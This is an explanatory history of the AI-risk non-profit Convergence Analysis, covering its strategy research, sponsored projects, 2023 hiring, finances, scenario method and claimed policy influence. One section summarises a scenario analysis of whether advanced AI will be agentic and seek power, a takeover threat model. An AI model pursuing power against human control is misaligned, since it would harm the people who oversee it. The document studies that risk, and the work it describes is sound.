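# Convergence Analysis: its 2023 expansion and 2024 relaunch as an AI research institute

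## Convergence Analysis before the expansion, 2017 to 2022

Convergence Analysis is a small non-profit that researches how to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. It began in 2017 as a collaboration between two researchers, David Kristoffersson and Justin Shovelain. They then studied existential risk as a whole, meaning the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. A US charity was set up in 2018. From 2021 the collaborators prepared to build a larger institution, and in 2023 they hired a team. On 7 March 2024 they publicly relaunched Convergence Analysis as an institute for AI scenario and governance research.

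Most of these dates come from the organisation itself. *Announcing Convergence Analysis* (Kristoffersson and Cheng, 2024) puts the collaboration in 2017 to 2021 and the groundwork for an institution in 2021 to 2023. The charity's founding year comes from Cause IQ, a database of US non-profits and their tax filings. "2023 relaunch" and "2024 launch" refer to the same process. In March 2024 Kristoffersson and Cheng wrote that they had brought ten people together over the past year, so most of the recruiting happened in 2023 and the publicity came once the team was in place. Convergence's review of 2024, published on LessWrong, likewise calls that year the first full one with the new team. The word "announcing" can mislead, since the organisation had existed in some form for about seven years by March 2024.

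The 2024 announcement concerns transformative AI, a common term in this field for AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Convergence posted the announcement, like its published early research, on two discussion sites. The EA Forum serves the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. LessWrong serves the rationalist community, where AI risk has long been a main subject. Authors on both sites publish without peer review. Readers vote and comment on posts, and for Convergence's early work those comments are the closest thing to an outside assessment.

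### Research on strategy

In the early years Kristoffersson and Shovelain tried to work out which goals and plans would lower existential risk the most, rather than concentrating on one danger. They called this strategy research. In an article published before the end of January 2020, Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson define it as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal" and explain why Convergence was founded.

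In the article, strategy research comes after values research and before tactics research and implementation. Values research is the study of what people should care about, and it produces a broad goal such as minimising existential risk. Strategy research covers how best to reach that goal, for instance how to divide money and effort between different risks. Tactics research works out one part of the resulting plan in detail. If the plan includes easing the competition around human-level AI, a tactical question would be how to foster trust between the American and Chinese governments. Rozendal and colleagues argue that people who skip strategy research still act on a strategy, but an unexamined one, such as "when something seems important, try to persuade influential people of that".

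Rozendal and colleagues argued for giving strategy priority because nobody working on existential risk yet knew with much confidence which actions help, which make no difference and which do harm. They thought acting without that knowledge could teach something but could also do damage that is hard to undo. For example, a clumsy approach to the wrong policymakers could make governments take the subject less seriously. Strategy research is further from action, which leaves more time to catch mistakes. They also modeled the value of research at each level as an S-curve. Progress is slow while the questions are unclear, speeds up once researchers have sorted them, and slows again once the big questions have been answered or proved intractable. At that point, extra effort should move to the next level down. They judged that existential risk researchers had roughly settled the field's values but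 had barely started on its strategy.

The S-curve is a proposal, and the article offers no data for it. Convergence also had an interest in the conclusion, since the article recommended that donors fund new organisations for existential risk strategy while explaining why Convergence existed. The sharpest objection came from a commenter named Max, who thought that this kind of research had already found nearly all the important considerations it reliably could, and that more probably existed but lay out of its reach. Kristoffersson was more optimistic. Max pointed out that the two views led to different predictions, and that Convergence could settle the matter by producing valuable strategy research within the next few years. Convergence replied that it hoped to do so sooner rather than later, though foundational work might need time.

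*Four components of strategy research* (MichaelA, Shovelain and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up published on 30 January 2020, splits the activity into four parts: mapping the possible actions and consequences, combining actions into strategies, modelling what each strategy would cause, and choosing between strategies. (MichaelA is the forum name of Michael Aird, who wrote for Convergence at the time.) Most of the argument concerns the second part. Funding doctorates in biosecurity, recruiting senior researchers to the subject and introducing experts to policymakers are separate actions, but their effects depend on one another and on the order of the actions, so comparing them one at a time would miss these interactions.

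The first commenter found this "fairly intuitive" and asked what was new. Aird replied that good models often look obvious once someone has written them down, and gave supply and demand as an example. Another commenter suspected that modelling causes would be the hard part and asked whether Convergence had done any. Aird said related work would come out soon. As the exchange suggests, Convergence's early output consisted largely of frameworks for thinking about risk, with far fewer findings about any particular risk.

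In February 2020 Convergence Analysis published posts on the harm that well-meaning people can do. An information hazard is a risk that arises from true information, for example when a biologist publishes a result that a terrorist could use. The series *Information hazards and downside risks* aimed to clarify the concept, relate it to other unintended effects and offer rules of thumb for handling it. A post of 20 February described information hazards as one kind of downside risk, the risk that an altruistic action has bad effects or even does more harm than good overall. A post of 23 February argued that many people should consider the harm they might cause by developing or sharing true information, and that researchers had particular reason to do so.

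Readership seems to have been modest. On LessWrong's *Information hazards* topic page, the two posts have 23 and 18 points from reader votes, while a post from the following month about LessWrong's own policy on such hazards has 48. Votes are a crude measure of influence, since a post can matter a good deal to a few people in a position to use it.

Besides writing posts, the founders advised individuals and groups, according to Kristoffersson and Cheng, who name only Lionheart Ventures, an investment firm. A former intern, whom St Anne's College's *Lionheart Ventures* page quotes, describes start-ups pitching to the firm and a team that wants to make humanity more resilient and lower existential risk. Such a client is attractive to a strategy group because an investor decides which technologies get money early on. Kristoffersson and Cheng do not describe the advice or say whether it changed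 an investment. According to Cause IQ's entry for the charity, Convergence advised organisations at the forefront of AI on ethical and safe decisions.

### The charity as a home for other projects

The charity also acted as a fiscal sponsor, meaning that it received and spent money for projects that were not themselves charities. This spares small groups from setting up their own legal entities. Cause IQ lists three programme areas for Convergence: existential risk strategy research, Modeling Cooperation, and Technologies for Pandemic Defence. Only the first is the founders' own work, so the charity's income is a poor measure of what they had to spend on their research.

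Modeling Cooperation is an independent group of software engineers and researchers who study competition between AI developers. According to its own account, *Modeling AI competition dynamics for better governance*, the group started in 2019, after its members had taken part in AI Safety Camp, a programme that puts people into teams to try out research on AI risk. Under Convergence's sponsorship, it revised a mathematical model of AI competition and built a tool to run the model many times with random inputs. Its main publication from these years is an August 2021 report, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021). The report examines whether a race between AI firms would be safer if they promised to give away a large share of any extremely large profits.

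They start from a model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. Each firm has some capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the firm with the highest score builds transformative AI first. The winner's *s* is the probability that no disaster follows. Enmity (*e*) measures how bad a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. At *e* = 0.4, a firm minds losing 40 per cent as much as it minds a disaster. If all firms know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a margin *Δ*, the leader's best choice of safety is *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a narrow lead or high enmity makes a disaster more likely.

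The windfall clause reduces enmity between the firms. If the winner must donate a share *τ* of the prize, losers get some value from the gifts, so losing is less bad for them. Enmity falls to *e* × (1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*), where *d* measures how much firms dislike the donations, on the same scale as enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 without a clause and 0.68 if the firms pledge half the windfall and *d* is 0.3. If they pledge everything, the effective enmity is zero and the winner takes no risk.

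Firms would still have to want to sign. Bova and colleagues find that in a moderately dangerous race between two firms, both expect to gain from pledging the whole windfall if *d* is at most about 0.4. More competitors or greater enmity raise that limit, so firms have the most reason to sign when the race is at its worst. Even after learning who is ahead, firms rarely have reason to prefer having no clause. These results rest on the generous assumptions that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, that a disaster hurts all firms equally, and that the winner keeps the promise. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption may fail, because a firm with such a windfall might gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

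Convergence and Modeling Cooperation were close. Bova and colleagues thank Convergence as their fiscal sponsor and Kristoffersson for comments, and their co-author Benjamin Harack had given feedback on both of Convergence's posts about strategy research. Modeling Cooperation has since moved towards software, and its main product is now the platform for Intelligence Rising, a series of workshops in which officials, executives and academics play through a simulated AI race. About 1,000 people have taken part over five years, but the workshops have used the software only in the last two years.

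There are far fewer records of Technologies for Pandemic Defence. Cause IQ describes its work as research on pandemics and technologies to counter them, including outbreak simulations, economic analysis and policy proposals, along with advisory work and advocacy. Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs commit part of their gains to good causes, gave the project general support. The Cause IQ description includes no results, so it is hard to judge what the project achieved.

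### AI Clarity and the turn to AI

AI took up a growing part of Convergence's own work well before the relaunch. The clearest sign is that "AI Clarity", the name used for its programme on AI scenarios in Convergence Analysis' review of its work in 2024, was already in use in the first half of 2021. That was when the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants on existential risk and whose largest funder is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended funding for the project. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $103,000 for "Convergence: Project AI Clarity" and, on a separate line, $13,000 for "Convergence" in general, with Convergence Analysis as the receiving charity for both.

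This is better evidence than a later recollection because an outside body published it at the time. However, SFF's list does not describe the project, so the shared name does not prove that the 2021 project was already about scenario planning, the method of describing several plausible futures and testing strategies against each. A place on the list is also not a general endorsement. SFF designed its process to favour projects that at least one of its advisers was excited about, and it warns that the results do not represent the group's average opinion. The grant does show that Convergence had a distinct AI project that a funder was willing to pay for about two years before the main hiring.

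Kristoffersson and Cheng explain the change by saying that timelines to advanced AI (estimates of how long it will take to arrive) had shortened, and that society urgently needed clarity about the paths ahead and the right actions to take. Rozendal and colleagues had considered timelines a few years earlier and reached the opposite conclusion. They reasoned that the sooner human-level AI is likely to arrive, the stronger the case for acting on one's best guess instead of patiently building a strategy from the top down. But they were very unsure of the dates, and so "reluctant to act as if timelines are short". The hasty actions they thought often had serious drawbacks or caused harm included raising the alarm without nuance and trying to build a capable and reputable research field rapidly.

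A team of ten, mostly assembled in about a year, and a programme to inform the public are closer to that kind of action than anything Convergence had done before. This is consistent with the older argument, which depended on a premise about timing that the founders had since revised. Kristoffersson and Cheng cite no forecast for the revision, although they chose to begin with scenarios in which transformative AI arrives in fewer than 15 years. Shorter timelines may be only part of the explanation. The groundwork for a larger institution began in 2021, and by then Kristoffersson and Shovelain had been arguing for more than a year that their field needed more strategy organisations and more money to run them.

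## The people hired and how they were employed

By the launch in March 2024, Kristoffersson and Shovelain had at least six researchers working with them: Elliot McKernon, Justin Bullock, Christopher DiCarlo, Deric Cheng, Corin Katzke and Zershaaneh Qureshi. Posts and online profiles show roughly when each researcher was already working for Convergence, but any of the six may have started weeks or months earlier.

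### The new researchers

The earliest dated sign of the hiring is McKernon's edit, on 9 May 2023, to LessWrong's topic page on Convergence, *Convergence Analysis (org)* (McKernon, 2023), which describes it as "an X-risk impact organisation focused on AI strategy research". Users of the site can edit such pages, so the edit alone does not prove that he worked for Convergence. But he wrote an article for Humanist Perspectives later that year, and its author page, *Dr. Elliot McKernon*, describes him as a writer at Convergence, "a growing non-profit". He had completed a doctorate in mathematics at the University of Manchester in 2020 and then worked as a science communicator. His title later became researcher, and in 2024 he wrote mostly about AI regulation.

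Bullock and DiCarlo appear in September 2023, when they published a LessWrong post with McKernon. Bullock's LessWrong profile, *Justin Bullock*, has posts from as early as November 2021, but the early ones are chapters of a personal series about humanity losing control to machines, with no apparent link to Convergence. Bullock was the most established academic among the recruits. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Justin Bullock*, he is a scholar of public policy and administration who was a tenured professor at Texas A&M University and then became an affiliate of the University of Washington. Kristoffersson and Cheng call both Bullock and DiCarlo senior researchers. Bullock edited an academic handbook on AI governance, while DiCarlo had a book and a podcast for a general audience.

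Cheng came from the technology industry. Cheng's EA Forum profile, *Deric Cheng*, lists three years building prototypes at Google, including software for a new version of its Glass headset, and then a job as the fifth software engineer at Alchemy, which provides infrastructure for the Ethereum blockchain. At Convergence, Cheng began as a policy researcher and special projects lead, according to *Deric Cheng*, a profile on the organisation-chart site The Org. The job included managing the public launch planned for early 2024, so Cheng must have joined before then. It also included designing Convergence's theory of change, its account of how its activities are supposed to lead to the outcome it wants. This is a surprising task for a recruit from software, since the founders specialised in strategy. However, people often write such profiles themselves, and this one may overstate Cheng's share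 of the work. Cheng later led the research on AI governance.

Katzke and Qureshi had probably both joined Convergence by the end of 2023, because the *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* names only two other people as arriving during 2024. Katzke's first dated work for Convergence is a February 2024 article on scenario planning. Qureshi's name appears on Convergence posts from spring 2024, including a 3 May research agenda written with Bullock, Katzke and Kristoffersson.

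### Board and operations

The website Siviq republishes Convergence's Form 990s, the public tax returns that US non-profits file each year, for 2022, 2023 and 2024. All three list the same board members: Kristian Rönn, Andrew Stewart and Shovelain, who was president. Rönn and Stewart each spent about an hour a week on the role. Kristoffersson was chief executive. The 2024 return also gives Shovelain that title, but this looks like a clerical error, since the same form misspells Shovelain's name and the earlier returns list only one chief executive.

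The board approves the pay of the chief executive and other officers, so its independence matters. In each return, Convergence counted all three voting members as independent, including Shovelain, a co-founder who worked 40 hours a week. In a note attached to the same returns, it claimed only that a majority of its board was independent.

Harry Day was Convergence's first chief operating officer. Siviq's copy of the 2022 return lists Day as secretary and treasurer, working 40 hours a week, but does not show when that year Day started. Convergence therefore seems to have found someone to run its operations before it hired most of the researchers, which fits its account of laying the groundwork first. Day left during 2024, and Michael Keough took over operations and became secretary and treasurer.

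### Eight, nine or ten people

Convergence has published different figures for the size of its team. Kristoffersson and Cheng counted ten people in the launch post of March 2024. Convergence's review of 2024 gives eight at the start of that year and nine at the end. That increase is consistent with the staff changes in the review, in which Day left and Keough and a new researcher, Gwyn Glasser, joined.

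Neither document lists the whole team. The founders, Day and the six researchers make nine people at the launch, while the launch post gives ten and the review starts at eight. By the end of the year the same count is ten, compared with the review's nine. So the review probably leaves out one of the people named here, perhaps someone who worked part-time. Bullock, for example, also had university affiliations.

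The tenth person in the launch post is harder to explain. If Keough and Glasser had both arrived before Day left, the team would briefly have reached ten even by the review's way of counting. But Glasser's first dated publication with Convergence is from October 2024, and there is no sign that either was there in March. The launch post may be based on a broader definition of the team. On any of these counts, Convergence had grown from two founders and occasional collaborators to a standing group of eight to ten.

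### A team without employees

Convergence paid these people as contractors, so legally none of them were employees. Contractors work under a service agreement instead of an employment contract and normally handle their own taxes and insurance. Convergence reported zero employees and no salary spending in each of the three returns. But in its review for readers and donors, it called the cost of the team "salaries and associated costs", which fairly describes what the money was for but not the legal arrangement.

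Convergence's spending on research contractors rose from $87,693 in 2022 to $452,641 in 2023. These totals include people on the projects it sponsored, because those teams pay their people through contracts that Convergence provides, according to its *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*. The returns break down spending by programme, so most of the sponsored work can be separated from the founders' own.

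| Programme spending | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk strategy research (Convergence's own) | $11,708 | $284,517 | $701,434 |
| Modeling Cooperation (sponsored) | $58,145 | $113,591 | $28,628 |
| Technologies for Pandemic Defence (sponsored) | $17,840 | $86,446 | $26,630 |
| Total | $87,693 | $484,554 | $756,692 |

In 2022 all programme spending went to research contractors, so only 13 per cent of the contractor money went to Convergence's own research. The rest went to the two sponsored projects. In 2023 the programmes also spent $31,913 on other costs such as travel, software and rent. Even if all of that belonged to Convergence's own programme, at least $252,000 in contractor fees went to its own research. Total contractor spending grew about fivefold between the two years, but contractor spending on Convergence's own research grew more than twentyfold. The returns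 support the claim that Convergence built its research team in 2023.

The figure for 2022 probably understates the founders' effort. Convergence spent another $46,731 on management services that year and $114,384 in 2023, outside the three programmes. Both returns list Shovelain, Kristoffersson and Day as each working 40 hours a week, but list their pay as zero. They may have worked unpaid, or Convergence may have paid them as contractors and recorded the fees under management. The returns do not name the recipients of the management fees.

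The accounts are easier to read for 2024. Siviq's copy of that year's return lists $661,173 in "team fees" and, separately, $55,258 in "sponsee fees", which is exactly what the two sponsored projects cost. If the team fees covered the eight or nine people in Convergence's review, the average was between $73,000 and $83,000 per person. This is a rough estimate, since some people may have worked part-time or been paid under another heading. Convergence also reported that no contractor received more than $100,000. No outside accountant audited or reviewed the accounts in any of the three years, so all these figures rely on Convergence's own bookkeeping.

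Convergence spent $491,554 abroad in 2024, about half of its total spending. Of this, $244,605 went to the United Kingdom, $83,908 to Canada and $77,673 to Hong Kong. The rest went to nine other countries, in amounts ranging from $27,993 for Switzerland to $824 for Sweden. Convergence had no office or employee in any of these countries.

These locations only partly match the review, which places the team in the UK, the US, Canada and Portugal. Portugal received just $7,448, and the review does not mention Hong Kong. Sponsored projects cost only $55,258 altogether, so at least $22,000 of the Hong Kong money must have gone to Convergence's own work. The return does not identify the person or firm that received it.

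In its returns, Convergence reported foreign spending only for Europe as a whole, with $58,145 in 2022 and $228,757 in 2023. The 2022 figure exactly matches the cost of Modeling Cooperation that year, which suggests that Convergence was already paying people abroad before the expansion, but mainly for a project it sponsored. It could then use the same arrangement for its own recruits.

### What the arrangement made easy and what it left fragile

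An employer usually has to register, run a payroll and follow local employment law in each country where its staff live. By using contractors, Convergence could recruit people wherever they lived, with one or two people handling operations. It could also add researchers quickly when money came in and avoid long commitments that future grants might not cover. Convergence was a charity that relied on donations and had spent less than $12,000 on its own research programme in 2022, so hiring contractors was probably the only practical way to assemble an international team within a year.

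The same flexibility makes a team easier to lose, because contractors often have less protection than employees if the work stops and may have little reason to wait for the next grant. In March 2025 Convergence had money only until June, so a researcher with an offer from a better-funded organisation would have had to weigh it against a contract that might not last through the summer. Using contractors also carries a legal risk. In many countries the authorities can reclassify a contractor who works full-time for one client as an employee, and the client may then owe taxes and benefits. Nothing in the returns suggests that this has happened to Convergence.

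Another weak point was the operations team, which Convergence called "very small". In 2023 and 2024 one person was secretary and treasurer and also kept the books. Day held these jobs first, and Keough took over within months of Convergence's public launch. The treasurer also reviewed the tax return in both years, and the other board members received copies. The chairman, who did not keep the books, had reviewed the 2022 return. Small charities often combine these jobs, but doing so makes errors easier to miss, and a single resignation can take away much of the organisation's administrative knowledge.

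### Where the recruits went

By late 2026, at least three of the six researchers had moved on. Qureshi was writing for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with a large social impact, by 24 February 2026, when it published Qureshi's *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (2026). In August 2026, the team page of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US AI policy group, listed Bullock as vice president of policy.

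Cheng is now director of research at the Windfall Trust, a non-profit that wants everyone to share in the economic benefits of advanced AI. Cheng's own profile, as of October 2026, lists this job as current and the one at Convergence as former. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *How to Rebuild the Social Contract After AGI (with Deric Cheng)* also introduces Cheng in that role.

The evidence about the other three is weaker. Katzke co-wrote a paper that Convergence published in January 2025, and two months later Convergence was planning a book tour for DiCarlo. McKernon's LessWrong profile, *Elliot Mckernon*, still listed him as a researcher at Convergence in March 2026, but its newest post was then more than a year old, and people often don't update such profiles when they change jobs.

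The contractor arrangement may not have caused the departures. Qureshi, Bullock and Cheng all went to organisations concerned with the effects of advanced AI, and Convergence was short of money, which would have been a reason to leave under any kind of contract. Cheng's move shows how much the work of such a small team can depend on one person. In March 2025 Convergence called the AGI Social Contract its largest current initiative. The project's purpose is to find economic policies for a world with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. In the October 2026 profile, Cheng has left Convergence but still leads the project, and describes it as a consortium of experts.

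## The new mission, the three programmes and their first-year results

While it was hiring, Convergence also narrowed its subject to AI, though its formal purpose as a charity is much broader. Its mission, as listed in the *Convergence Analysis* entry on the charity-rating site Charity Navigator, is to "improve the long-term prospects of human civilization to survive and thrive". It is meant to do this by researching the future of civilisation, applying the findings to the risks civilisation faces, and educating the public about them. Convergence still used this wording in its tax return for 2024, the year of the relaunch.

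In its March 2024 launch post, Convergence Analysis gave its mission as designing "a safe and flourishing future for humanity" once transformative AI exists. On its EA Forum profile, it refers to the danger more directly, writing of "minimizing the existential risk from AI". A donation page titled *Convergence Analysis* has the new mission at the top and an older description underneath. The older text covers advanced technologies in general, with nuclear technology and bioengineering as examples alongside AI, and describes the core activity as building "stronger theoretical foundations for existential risk reduction".

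All four texts express hope for a thriving long-term future. Apart from the focus on AI, the main change is from the basic research described on the older page to the public outreach and reports on particular policies promised in the newer texts. Public education was already one of the charity's formal purposes, but Convergence had published little for a general audience before 2023.

### The theory of change

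The launch post divides the work into understanding the problem, describing what people can do about it, and spreading the results, with a programme for each. Scenario Research, which soon became AI Clarity, studies how AI might develop. Governance Recommendations, later AI Governance, examines specific policy proposals. Convergence thought many such proposals were circulating without detailed work on their feasibility, effectiveness or possible side effects. AI Awareness takes the findings to policymakers and the public through books, podcasts and talks.

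Convergence Analysis' May 2024 research agenda, *AI Clarity*, explains how the institute's research is supposed to reduce risk. Better research should help researchers and the public agree more on the key issues, governments adopt better policies, and funders back more useful projects. The plan assumes that confusion is a large part of the problem. Clearer research would presumably help less where governments or companies understand the risks but have other interests.

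The agenda also covers how the work could backfire, a subject the founders had written about in 2020. Detailed scenarios might show developers a faster route to advanced AI or attract more investment in it. Convergence planned to watch how people used its research and to publish general insights rather than sensitive technical details. The risk became more concrete in February 2025, when Convergence released a 171-page report on seven plausible paths to transformative AI by 2035.

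### How the scenario method works

Katzke gives the fullest explanation of the method in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a post published on 10 February 2024, a month before the launch. He starts with strategic parameters, which are uncertain features of the world that affect which strategies would work, such as how soon transformative AI arrives and how hard it is to make it safe. A scenario is a combination of values for these parameters. Researchers then assess how a strategy would perform in each scenario, considering both the ways a catastrophe could happen (threat models) and the ways to avoid one (theories of victory).

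In the EA Forum copy of the post, Katzke combines three timelines for artificial general intelligence (business as usual, about 20 years, about 5 years) with three levels of difficulty for technical safety, giving nine scenarios. Researchers who look at one parameter at a time would miss how the two interact. A longer timeline may look better on its own, but if safety turns out to be easy, advanced AI might do so much good that an earlier arrival would be better.

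Adding parameters soon produces too many combinations to reason through one by one. Katzke puts the limit at about four to six parameters. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, calculates in its notes on the post that ten parameters with five values each give 9,765,625 scenarios. Katzke describes several ways around this. Hua and Belfield, who studied European competition law, had 486 combinations and mostly assessed one parameter at a time. Kilian and colleagues had 14 parameters and more than 15 million combinations, so they surveyed experts and used a computer to find four clusters in the answers. Clarke and colleagues mapped how 26 parameters influence one another and the chance of catastrophe. Katzke thought the map was useful but fragile, because it depends on getting the causal links right at the start.

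In April 2024, Katzke applied the method to a single question in Convergence Analysis' *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*. An agent, roughly, has something like beliefs and goals, makes plans and acts on them. The fear is that a very capable agent would seek power because power helps with almost any goal. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had set out this argument in six premises. Katzke assumed that the AI would be superhuman at every important task, which left the premises that transformative AI will be agentic and that agentic transformative AI will seek power.

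Both are open to doubt. Eric Drexler had argued that superintelligence could consist of many separate services, such as translation, that have no need for far-reaching plans. Dmitri Gallow had argued that power is only weakly useful across the full range of possible goals. Katzke replied that real systems will probably have goals closer to human ones, for which power is often useful. Even then, an AI driven by a tangle of competing habits might be brilliant at its tasks and still not pursue power. Since neither question has a settled answer, Katzke combined them into four scenarios and suggested a strategy for each:

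| | Power-seeking by default | No power-seeking by default |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents by default** | Avoid building transformative AI | Work with AIs as collaborators and put other dangers first |
| **No agents by default** | Avoid building agents and quickly develop defences against them | Use AIs as tools and focus on dangers such as misuse |

In the lower left scenario, most developers have no reason to build agents, but a single developer who builds one anyway could endanger everyone. AI services might help build defences in time. In the upper right scenario, people might have to treat AIs as peers if being an agent gives a system moral status.

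Katzke called these suggestions speculative. They also cover only part of the method, since each strategy appears in just one scenario. A full test would evaluate each strategy in all four. A ban on transformative AI, for example, might prevent a catastrophe in the upper-left scenario but give up useful tools for little gain in the lower-right one. Convergence seems to have come closer to this in December 2024, when it published an analysis with Sammy Martin of Polaris Ventures. They compared cooperative development, an attempt by one side to gain a strategic advantage, and a global moratorium under different timelines and levels of technical difficulty.

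### Scenarios and forecasts

Katzke argues for scenarios because AI forecasts have a poor record. Experts disagree widely, and their answers change with the wording of the question. Forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, but there has been no earlier transition to transformative AI. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress run by the forecasting site Metaculus, the predictions only narrowly beat chance, although another analysis of different AI questions was more favourable. The Forecasting Research Institute later had experts and successful forecasters debate existential risks for months, but they still did not converge on the risk from AI.

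Commenters on the LessWrong version questioned some of this evidence. One cited Peter McCluskey, a forecaster in the institute's tournament, who had not noticed anyone there with substantial expertise in machine learning. If he was right, the failure to agree is less puzzling and is weaker evidence of what good forecasters could achieve. The commenter thought a better tournament would be fairly simple to design, though expensive, but saw a deeper problem in that many of the people best placed to predict AI progress work at the leading labs and cannot share what they know.

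In another exchange, a commenter disputed Katzke's claim that the clusters of Kilian and colleagues are only as reliable as the expert forecasts behind them. The commenter argued that experts may disagree about when advanced AI will arrive but agree on what would follow from an early or late arrival, so scenarios could be more accurate than the forecasts. Katzke accepted this in principle but replied that experts would have to agree on a great many relationships, since 14 parameters form 91 pairs, and that the wording of questions might distort their answers.

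Katzke and the commenter also disagreed about what counts as success. Katzke wanted the yearly risk to keep falling, because a constant 1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe adds up to about 63 per cent over a century. The commenter replied that a constant risk would be fine if it were low enough for humanity to expect millions of years without a catastrophe, and Katzke agreed.

The objections weaken the case against forecasting more than the case for scenarios, which Katzke had presented as a complement to forecasts. When a strategy works in some futures and fails in others, scenario planners still need forecasts to judge which futures are more likely. Convergence also studied forecasts. In March 2024 it published a long review of predictions about transformative AI, and in May it followed with an analysis of a forecasting model from the research group Epoch.

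### Promises and outputs

In the launch post, Convergence listed several outputs for the next three months, two major reports on scenarios for 2024, and three public projects already under way. The table compares these plans with Convergence's 2024 review and the posting dates on the LessWrong topic page that McKernon edited.

| Plan in March 2024 | Result |
|---|---|
| Theory of change report, by June | Short account in the AI Clarity agenda, 3 May 2024; no separate report in the review |
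| Research agendas for scenarios and governance, by June | Scenario agenda, 3 May 2024; no governance agenda in the review |
| Chip registration report, by June | 12 April 2024 |
| Review of AI regulation, by June | 28 May 2024 |
| Series of scenario articles, by June | Four articles, 22 March to 4 May 2024 |
| Two major scenario reports, in 2024 | Neither in the review's 2024 list; two long reports in February 2025 |
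| *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* | October 2024 |
| *Building a God*, a book by DiCarlo | January 2025 |
| *All Thinks Considered*, DiCarlo's podcast | 23 episodes by the end of 2024 |

Convergence delivered most of the short-term work on time. In the spring, the team posted articles every week or two on topics such as cybersecurity, open-source models and AI-related weapons risks, and the regulatory review grew out of these. The gaps are mostly in the work meant to combine the research. By May, the AI Clarity agenda no longer mentioned two major reports and instead described a series of blog posts. The long reports of February 2025 covered paths to transformative AI and the results of a conference, but Convergence does not say whether they replaced the two it had planned.

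Some of the year's output came more from projects the new researchers brought with them than from the new programmes. Work on the handbook had started in 2020, and it was with the publisher by March 2024. DiCarlo's podcast was already coming out every two weeks. Convergence also wrote a report on training data attribution, which means tracing a model's outputs back to the data it learned from. The report grew out of research that the Future of Life Foundation had commissioned. According to Kristoffersson's LessWrong profile, the team did the work in June 2024. The review dates the report to July, but it only appeared on LessWrong in January 2025.

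For AI Awareness, Convergence reports 184,000 views on TikTok, appearances in ten media outlets and more than 200 newsletter subscriptions. These figures measure reach, and Convergence gives no evidence on whether the audience understood AI risk better afterwards.

### Claims of influence on policy

Convergence's most ambitious claim, made in its review, is that its advice "directly informed" a rule on reporting by AI developers proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. Convergence also says its report on model registries, written with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, directly influenced US regulation. In the report, Convergence proposed that developers register advanced models with the government, so that regulators would know as much about AI as they do about other risky industries.

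The dates do not support the second claim with respect to the proposed text. BIS published its proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, nearly four weeks before the registry report came out on 7 October. The deadline for public comments was four days after the report, so Convergence could have used it to argue for changes to the final version. Convergence could also have advised BIS privately before September, and in March it had published a shorter review of existing rules on model registries.

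Even so, outsiders had limited room to influence the proposal. BIS would have required companies to report every quarter any plans to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or acquire a very large computing cluster. It would then have sent them questions about security and safety tests, which they would have had to answer within 30 days. As BIS pointed out, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already dictated much of this. The proposal does not mention Convergence. Other groups also tried to shape the rule. On the last day for comments, the Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for* Establishment of Reporting Requirements (Chaudhry, 2024) asked for broader reporting and a registry of AI chips.

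The policy soon lost its political backing. By the end of January 2025, President Trump had revoked Biden's order and issued a new one telling officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one (Federal Register, 2025). The rule still had some legal basis, because BIS had also relied on the Defense Production Act. Convergence's review, published in March 2025, does not mention the revocation, although this change greatly affects the value of any influence Convergence had.

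Convergence says the drafters of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU's AI Act, adopted its recommendations and some of its wording. The review does not quote the wording or identify the passage, so it is hard to tell whether the contribution was distinctive or whether several groups had proposed the same idea.

Convergence makes a more modest claim about its work on chips, which called for manufacturers to register advanced AI chips so that governments could trace them. It says this work led to a joint proposal with researchers from the policy institutes RAND, CNAS and IAPS, and that the proposal reached the House Foreign Affairs Committee through Representative Michael McCaul in April 2024. Since Convergence's report appeared on 12 April, the joint work probably began before publication or moved very quickly. The review cites no bill or committee record,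 and Convergence acknowledges that the proposal was eventually set aside.

### Outside evidence

The best independent account concerns the AI Scenarios Network, which Convergence started in July 2024. Convergence calls it the first coalition of AI scenario researchers from different organisations, with more than 30 experts. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes it as "an informal study group founded by Convergence Analysis". The Centre's researchers met regularly in the group with people from other organisations to discuss and criticise one another's scenarios, and also sought informal feedback from Convergence's own scenario programme.

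The think tank used these discussions for its own study. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) present five possible futures. They chose nine yes-or-no parameters, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, then removed implausible or less relevant combinations from the 512 possible and grouped the rest. This closely resembles the method Katzke had described, but the think tank credits earlier work, including Norwegian security planning. The network therefore seems to have been useful to researchers outside Convergence, although it is unclear how much it changed their conclusions.

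BlueDot's notes on Katzke's post are a smaller sign of interest, and are consistent with Convergence's claim that courses used its work. No one outside Convergence appears to have evaluated the three programmes. Charity Navigator's entry covers accountability, such as whether the charity has a records policy, but does not assess the research.

### Threshold 2030 and the turn to economics

Convergence's largest event of the year was Threshold 2030, a conference on the economic effects of AI that it hosted with Metaculus in Boston on 30 and 31 October 2024. Convergence's *Conference Report* counts 30 participants, while the annual review gives 25. The participants included economists, forecasters and people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the UN and the OECD.

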